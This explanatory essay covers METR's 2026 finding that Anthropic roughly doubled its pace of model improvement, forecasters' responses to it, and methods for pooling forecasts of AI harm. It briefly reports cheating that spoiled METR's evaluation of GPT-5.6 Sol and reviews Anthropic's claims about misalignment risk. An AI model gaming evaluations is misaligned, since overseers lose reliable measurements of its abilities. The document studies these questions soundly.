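From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much AI contributed, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing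 to sell shares to the public.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared score growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Quantity | METR's estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AECI relative to the earlier period | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval); 1.1 to 2.9 across other ways of analysing the data |
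| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | None reported |
| Anthropic's overall pace on well-specified tasks | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | Described as a guess |

The first three rows are still about test scores. METR's inside access added to an ordinary benchmark trend by supplying scores for unreleased models, giving METR a basis for the 80%, and letting it check whether faster growth in training compute explained the acceleration. METR is confident that compute growth did not explain it and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

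The public cannot check the basis for the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers go faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but it acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) attributes the conclusion to "most" of the METR staff who did the work, so it was not unanimous.

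A forecaster outside the company therefore has METR's judgment but not the evidence behind it, and has to consider how often METR would reach such a conclusion by mistake. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the finding probably did not result from confirmation bias.

The factor of two matters for policy because Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold there. The company counts AI as dramatically accelerating progress if capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.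 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data are consistent with a factor above or below two.

### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) derives this step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra had no part in METR's assessment and did not see the redacted material.

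Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. AI research assistants speed up only the second. Suppose each source used to provide half of all progress. For the total to double while compute grows at its old rate, better methods must contribute 1.5 instead of 0.5, which is three times as much. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. In the simple economic model that Cotra uses, labour and experiment compute matter equally:

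progress in methods = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute does not speed up, labour has to increase ninefold to triple progress in methods. Cotra gives a range of fourfold to ninefold, then raises the estimate to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner and each new discovery takes more work.

The answer is very sensitive to the measured speed-up. The table applies the same two steps to several of METR's figures, assuming that AI caused the whole speed-up and leaving out Cotra's final adjustment.

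| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in methods | Increase in labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 times |

METR's alternative analyses of the same benchmark data are thus consistent with anything from a modest productivity gain to a transformation of research. Cotra finds some support for a tenfold speed-up in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate theirs at about twelvefold. This support is weak; in May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

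### Faster automation and runaway acceleration

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions readers might draw. The first is that AI will soon fully automate AI research. The second is that an intelligence explosion will follow, in which progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

Automation could speed up research once or keep accelerating it, depending on whether each improvement shortens the time to the next. Suppose automation cuts the time for one step of progress from 12 months to 6. If each later step takes half as long as the one before (3 months, then 1.5, and so on), any number of steps would fit into a year. If every later step also takes 6 months, progress is twice as fast as before but doesn't accelerate further.

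Davidson updated strongly towards early automation, because AI was already better at research and improving faster than Davidson had realised, but updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks what METR's findings imply about each, with computing power held fixed.

The first condition is that more capable models do more research work. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate rise in capability scores came with a large rise in useful labour.

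Second, the extra labour has to produce more research even if computing power for experiments does not keep up. Some economists argue that a shortage of one input would cancel most of the gain from the other. Davidson thinks a twofold speed-up without faster growth in compute rules out the strongest version of this view, but updates only slightly on this point. The shortage could still appear later. Some new methods may also work only in larger models, so researchers could not discover them without more training compute.

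Third, the extra research has to improve the models. Part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, so Davidson slightly raises the estimate for this link.

Davidson adds that anyone who accepts that progress is faster has to strengthen at least one of these links. That is too strict, because something outside the loop could also have sped up progress. If Anthropic hired good researchers faster than before, its models would improve faster even if AI contributed nothing.

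The split between a strong and a moderate update is still sensible. A twofold speed-up is direct evidence that AI helps with research now, but only weak evidence about a loop with no human researchers, which nobody has yet observed. Davidson also points out that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without a runaway effect, and thinks the world could not handle that either.

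### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has published changes to its forecasts throughout 2026, which show how the same people responded to different evidence. Its first model, based on METR's time horizons, predicted when companies would rather lose all their human programmers than lose AI for programming. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

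By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had less faith in the time-horizon method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they said it was unclear which time horizon would amount to automated programming, or whether any finite one would. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, by estimating how often the part of the speed multiplier above 1 doubles. Programmers who work 1.5 times as fast with AI would work twice as fast after one doubling and three times as fast after two. The new methods made their forecast dates only slightly earlier.

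METR's assessment had a much larger effect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call it the biggest single influence on their new forecasts. They forecast when AI will reach the level of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November, every member of the team thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

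They estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. This fits METR's figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They then predicted the milestone in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |
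| Extend the trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date deserves the least trust. The model simulates many possible futures, and the team discarded those that did not match METR's estimate. When fewer than one run in 25 matches, the model may be wrong, and the remaining runs may match for the wrong reasons. When the team also required runs to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted dates moved later. The team looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusions, and it published quickly, accepting that the post might contain modelling errors. The other methods do not independently confirm the date, since most of them depend on information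 from or about Anthropic.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%. In November, however, the team judged the AI-driven speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be true if AI became useful to researchers at lower benchmark scores than the scenario assumed. In that case, forecasters who watched only the scores would have concluded that progress was behind the scenario.

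### Doubts about the factor of two

METR's figure falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the trend includes all developers' models. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold speed-up, it contributed a factor of about 1.3. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had already predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Much of the surprise at the 1.9 figure therefore comes from the choice of trend.

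Progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to models trained to reason at length. These models cannot easily explain METR's result, because developers introduced them during METR's earlier comparison period. But another new training method could have had a similar effect since then.

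Hiring is another possible explanation for the speed-up. dprkay, who attributes part of the speed-up to a one-off jump, notes that two of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes mention hiring, and one of them calls it the biggest factor. A third prefers an explanation that Anthropic redacted, revealing only that it does not involve AI. dprkay also doubts that Mythos models could have sped up progress as soon as they appeared, arguing that researchers need months to learn to use a new model well and to train the next one with its help.

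This reading is only partly reassuring. dprkay suspects that the speed-up was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached two only recently. If so, the pace was still rising at the end of the year, despite the lower average. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no change of pace afterwards, but thinks the internal scores of unreleased models rule this out.

Another problem, which Lorica (2026) raises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, is that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. This is worth taking seriously because the models did poorly on METR's own tests of research judgment. Faster progress on well-specified tasks brings full automation closer only to the extent that models also improve at the rest of the job.

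### A benchmark result and an observation compared

Cotra's responses differ most clearly. Cotra left the 10% forecast for full automation about the same after a model's time horizon came in at more than twice the previous model's, but called METR's assessment the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. Kokotajlo's two revisions are closer in size. The April revision cut the expected wait for automated programming by about 40%, and the November revision cut the wait for a superhuman AI researcher from about 26 months to at most 14, or by at least 45%. However, the April revision drew on three months of accumulated evidence, while the November revision came mainly from one document.

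The assessment deserves more weight than a single score because it covers more of the steps between agent performance and faster research. A time horizon doesn't show whether agents' code is good enough to use, whether they choose worthwhile experiments, or whether computing power limits the gains. An observed speed-up in research already reflects all three factors. However, agents that speed up research are still far from replacing researchers.

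Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance of full automation by the end of 2027. Faster growth in Anthropic's scores might be 1.5 times as likely if automation is that close than if it is further away, which would raise the forecast to 33%. METR's judgment that AI caused most of the acceleration might be twice as likely if automation is close, even after accounting for the faster scores, which would raise the forecast to 50%. In this example, the inside observation, which readers cannot check, changes the forecast more than the trend does.

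The ratios should be smaller for anyone who had followed the companies' statements. Six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. With ratios of 1.1 and 1.2, the same forecaster would move only from 25% to 31%. Mowshowitz made only minor changes for this reason, and argues that people who made major ones were correcting an earlier failure to update. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and worries that some forecasters now treat a serious possibility as the expected outcome.

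## Combining scores, trends and judgment in one forecast

After reading METR's assessment of Anthropic, some forecasters changed their minds a lot and others only a little. Part of the difference comes from how people combine new evidence with the trends and opinions they already have. The standard methods for doing this can give very different answers from the same inputs, especially when the event is rare.

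### Starting from a trend

The simplest method takes the trend's prediction as the default and changes it only for a stated reason. Research comparing experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas supports starting with the formula. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty such studies, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well. Meehl also explained when to overrule the formula. A formula based on a professor's habits might predict a trip to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore that prediction.

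A law that stops large training runs might justify departing from the trend. Most proposed adjustments are harder to justify because the trend already reflects the factors behind them. For example, moving a forecast date earlier because companies keep finding new training methods counts those methods twice, since earlier ones produced the trend. An adjustment would be justified only if the pace of new methods changed. Forecasting from a trend also fails for harms that have happened once or never, because they have no trend.

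### Pooling several forecasts

When several people forecast the same event, the obvious way to pool their answers is to average the probabilities. A common alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the n forecasters' odds together and takes the nth root:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 10%. Their odds are 0.0030 and 0.111. The square root of the product of these odds is 0.0183, which is a probability of 1.8%. The plain average of the two probabilities is 5.2%.

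| First forecast | Second forecast | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 45% | 44.5% |
| 0.3% | 10% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| 0.0001% | 10% | 5.0% | 0.03% |

The choice of formula hardly matters in the first row, but it changes the answer almost threefold in the second. When probabilities are small, the highest forecast largely determines the plain average. An extremely low forecast can drag down the geometric mean, and a forecast of 0% makes it zero. In a larger group, the median avoids both problems, but it also ignores an outlying forecaster who has good reasons.

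The better formula depends on why people disagree. If one of two theories is true but nobody knows which, the plain average is right, since a 50% chance of a 10% risk and a 50% chance of a 0.3% risk add up to 5.2%. If both people accept the same theory and have only misjudged its inputs, the geometric mean is better because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. Disagreements about dangerous AI usually involve both kinds of uncertainty, so an answer between 1.8% and 5.2% is reasonable here.

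Averaging can also leave a forecast too close to the base rate, the event's overall frequency. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) proves this for weighted averages of differing, well-calibrated forecasts. Suppose the base rate is 1% and two people with independent evidence both say 5%. Each person's evidence has multiplied the odds by about 5.2. Someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 5.2 twice and reach 22%, but either formula above gives 5%. If the two people had read the same evidence, 5% would be correct.

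The usual remedy is extremizing, which moves the pooled probability toward 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that a small move is more likely to help than to hurt. For rare harms, however, extremizing can move the forecast in the wrong direction. In the example, it would push 5% toward zero when the right answer is 22%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* therefore defines extremizing as a move away from the base rate, which is equivalent to the usual definition only when the base rate is 50%.

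*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) describes two ways to decide how far to extremize a combined forecast, or move it closer to 0% or 100%. Forecasters can try several formulas on past questions with known answers, or they can build a probability model of who knows what. The case for extremizing forecasts of AI harm is weak because few questions about it have known answers and many forecasters look at the same charts.

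Shared information also limits the value of a large panel. If the forecasters' errors have a correlation of r with one another, the average of n equally accurate forecasters is as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a panel of 77 is equivalent to about 3.2 independent forecasters, and adding more people can't raise that above about 3.3.

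### Weights from track records

A forecaster who has been right before seems to deserve more weight. One formal method weights people by the probability they gave to what happened. Suppose the forecasts of 0.3% and 10% are yearly risks of an epidemic, the two forecasters start with equal weights, and ten years pass without an epidemic. The first forecast implies a 97% chance of that outcome, and the second implies 35%. The forecasters' weights become 74% and 26%, and the weighted average of their forecasts falls from 5.2% to 2.9%.

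Ten years is far too long to wait, and AI would change so much in that time that the early years would be weak evidence about the later risk. The weights therefore have to come from forecasters' records on other questions, and skill at those may not carry over. Superforecasters did badly at forecasting AI benchmarks but came closest to the success rates in the biology laboratory trial. Weighting by record makes most sense for benchmark forecasts, which resolve every few months, while equal weights are a sensible default for forecasts of harm.

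### The IDEA protocol

Forecasters can also improve a pooled forecast by first improving the individual estimates. SaferAI's cyberattack studies used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Murray and colleagues describe the protocol as a modified Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in repeated rounds. They note that researchers also use the protocol in environmental risk assessment and political science.

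Each expert first studies the question alone and writes down a best guess, a range and a confidence level. The group then sees all the answers and discusses why they differ, but doesn't have to reach agreement. Everyone then makes a second estimate in private, and an organiser combines the second estimates using a formula.

Experts give ranges with different confidence levels, so the organiser rescales the ranges before combining them. If someone's best guess is 10% and they are 60% confident in a range of 5% to 15%, their 80% range extends 80/60 times as far on each side of the best guess, which gives 3.3% to 16.7%.

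The private first round stops the most senior person from setting everyone's answer, and the discussion exposes misread questions. But discussion can also make the members' errors more alike, which raises r in the formula above. The two discussion groups in SaferAI's pilot ended far apart, so an organiser who had run only one of them would have seen much less disagreement than there was. More discussion may not remove such disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI risk.

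### Forecasts recorded before the result

Forecasters can also decide how they will respond to a test before anyone runs it. They list the possible results, give each a probability, and write down the forecast they would make after it. Here is a hypothetical record for someone who currently gives a 10% chance that a dangerous capability will arrive by some date:

| Result for the next leading model | Chance of this result | Forecast afterwards |
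|---|---|---|
| Well below the trend | 20% | 4% |
| Close to the trend | 50% | 10% |
| Well above the trend | 20% | 16% |
| No usable measurement | 10% | 10% |

The forecasts in the last column, weighted by the chance of each result, average 10%, so the record is consistent with the current forecast. Once the result arrives, the forecaster looks up the matching forecast and needs a good reason to depart from it. This makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome score or overreact to an impressive one. The last row is worth including because tests sometimes fail. For example, cheating left METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with three incompatible estimates.

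Anthropic did something similar with CoBench, an internal test in which a model sees the company's code, logs and messages as they stood at a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. The company said in August 2026 that a model able to replace its research staff should score at least 85%. When Claude Mythos 5.1 scored below that, Anthropic counted this as evidence that the model could not replace them. A score above 85% would be much weaker evidence that a model could replace them, because Anthropic thinks a model with that ability might score far higher.

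The method fails when other news arrives with the result. If a developer releases a model with a high score and much stronger safeguards, the recorded answer accounts for the score but not the safeguards. People can also record an update that is too large, as the biology panel's fivefold rise after a passed test shows.

### Whose judgment for which link

So far these methods pool forecasts of one event. A forecast of harm depends on several linked events, and the same person is rarely the best judge of all of them.

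Suppose an AI evaluator gives a 90% chance that next year's models can run a whole cyberattack, and a 1% chance of a serious attack if they can. A security specialist gives 10% to each. Ignoring attacks by other means, their final forecasts are 0.9% and 1%, which are close only because their disagreements about the two probabilities offset each other. Any formula for pooling these forecasts gives about 1%. But if the evaluator is the better judge of models and the specialist the better judge of criminals, the forecast should be 90% × 10%, or 9%.

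The trend is the best starting point for forecasting the next score on a benchmark, since the 2025 survey of 421 people was only about as accurate as a formula. Forecasters judging what ability the score reflects should rely most on people who have read the agent's runs and can spot cheating or a faulty task.

Specialists in the field should judge whether the ability works in real conditions, but they need some outside data. The virologists' forecasts for the laboratory trial were far too high, so specialists may be better at naming the obstacles than at estimating how many people get past them. Superforecasters, who tend to start from how often similar things have happened, can check the specialists' estimates.

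Nobody has a good record of forecasting the last link, from usable ability to large-scale harm. Forecasts of it should start from incident data where they exist, as they do for cybercrime. Specialists in crime or terrorism can then estimate how many people want to cause such harm and what stops them. AI researchers have no special knowledge of either question.

### How METR combined its evidence

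METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's models show how evaluators assess risk when no single test is decisive. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covered Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic's tests had saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion.

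In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its ability. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend, based partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic. It also concluded that the model probably could not automate multi-week research projects fully and reliably. This fits what METR saw on an open-ended research task, where the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

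By September, METR was using its own tests to supplement other evidence. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic-supplied scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic researcher, and background trends. If the errors in those 212 scores had a correlation of 0.3, averaging the scores would be only about as precise as averaging three independent ones.

The three tests that METR ran itself were more useful because their results differed. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than earlier Claude models at training a small language model quickly on a limited budget, although METR thought Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. It was still below expert level at open-ended research and conceptual arguments, a weakness the researcher in the interview had also noticed. METR again judged that the model probably could not automate multi-week projects,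 and again gave no number. A source that METR could not disclose made it more confident about the upper limit, so outsiders cannot tell how much that source affected the conclusion.

Even a single combined score requires judgment to interpret. Anthropic scored Mythos 5.1 at 162 on the AECI (95% interval 158 to 169) and Mythos 5 at 159 (156 to 165). It interpreted the recent scores as a one-off jump followed by growth at the old pace, but METR, with inside access, later estimated that the pace had about doubled.

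METR prefers internal evidence. In late September, it thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers but unlikely to fully automate AI research. Its summary for the model (METR, 2026) records this view and refers readers to the later assessment for a broader view based on much more internal information.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because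 the models' abilities were limited, but they did not think Anthropic had shown that the models were free of misalignment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines claims that it grades in words. For example, it calls one severe form of hidden misalignment "very unlikely" based on four claims. It rates the misalignment "unlikely" based on each of two claims and "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the other two. Suppose these phrases mean 20% and 35%. If the four claims rest on independent evidence and the starting probability is 50%, multiplying the odds gives 1.8%, which is very unlikely. If all four rest on the same evidence, pooling them gives 27%. The conclusion therefore depends on how much the evidence overlaps, which the verbal grades do not convey.

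In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that safety standards are impossible while the evidence consists of opaque judgment, and that it is hard to set a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Forecasters outside the companies face the same difficulty. They should treat METR's successive conclusions about one company's models as one well-informed opinion that METR keeps revising, because those conclusions rely on shared staff, methods and data.

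### The forecast and the decision

A low forecast can still justify precautions, so people who want them don't need to inflate it. Suppose an epidemic would cost $1 trillion and has a 0.3% chance of happening in a given year. The expected cost is $3 billion a year, so a measure that cuts the risk by a third is worth up to $1 billion a year. Inflating the forecast to 1.5% would only make it harder to compare this measure with others and make the forecaster's record less accurate.

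Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours. A design with an estimated one such failure per 100 million hours is ten times too dangerous, even though any particular flight is unlikely to crash. AI companies' frameworks mostly limit what a model can do rather than the probability of harm, so a model can also cross a company's threshold while the estimated risk stays low. METR thought this might have happened with Anthropic's July models.

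Anthropic also gave Mythos 5.1 broader safeguards than it gave weaker models, even though it concluded that the model did not meet the company's threshold for helping to develop novel biological or chemical weapons. It reached that conclusion partly because the model seldom produced original ideas and its plans were too optimistic.

Sarma and colleagues add that people who accept the same forecast can reasonably make different choices because their goals, budgets and tolerance for risk differ. They also point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. A forecast is more useful if it gives the probability both with and without the policy. They recommend choosing in advance the events, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own, that would require planners to reconsider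 any assumption that advanced AI is far away.

### A worked forecast

The following forecast is an illustration, and most of its inputs are invented. In December 2026, a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that a single cyberattack will do at least $10 billion of damage during 2029. That probability depends partly on whether attackers have access to an AI agent that succeeds half the time at real intrusions that would take a person a month of work (167 hours).

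1. **Prior.** The forecaster puts the chance of such an attack at 4% if attackers have no such agent and 12% if they do. The threefold rise is similar to the one in the survey on computer worms. A panel gives a 10% chance that attackers will have the agent by the end of 2028. It also records that it would say 12% if the next leading model's time horizon for hacking came in at twice the trend.
2. **Score.** The trend points to 40 hours, and the new model measures 80. After ruling out cheating, the forecaster allows for measurement error by taking the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 57 hours.
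3. **Trend.** If horizons double every four months, agents reach 167 hours on the benchmark in about 6 months.
4. **Real-world discount.** A tenfold gap between tests and real work adds 13 months. Attackers get the ability about 7 months later still, when a comparable model becomes available to download. The total is about 27 months. If real-world horizons double only every eight months, it is 46 months.
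5. **Probability of the ability.** The end of 2028 is 24 months away. If these dates are typically wrong by nine months, and the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of meeting the deadline is 39% with the constant gap and about 1% with the growing one. Odds of two to one for the constant gap give 26%.
6. **Pooling.** The geometric mean of odds combines this 26% with the panel's 12% to give 18%.
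7. **Harm.** The final forecast is 0.18 × 12% + 0.82 × 4%, or 5.4%.

If the new model had been exactly on trend, the extrapolation would have given 21%, the panel about 10% and the pool 14%, for a final forecast of 5.2%. A horizon twice as long as expected therefore adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the probability of harm. The other inputs matter more:

| Input changed | Lower value | Higher value | Final forecast |
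|---|---|---|---|
| New model's horizon | On trend | Twice the trend | 5.2% to 5.4% |
| Gap between tests and real work | Thirtyfold | Fivefold | 5.8% down to 4.9% as the gap widens |
| Effect of the ability on the risk | Doubles it | Multiplies it by six | 4.7% to 7.6% |
| Yearly risk without the ability | 2% | 8% | 2.7% to 10.9% |

The last row assumes that the ability still triples the risk. If the errors in the inputs are independent, the combined range is about 3% to 12%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the yearly risk without the agent. No agent benchmark measures that risk, but the forecaster could narrow the estimate by studying the cost of past attacks.
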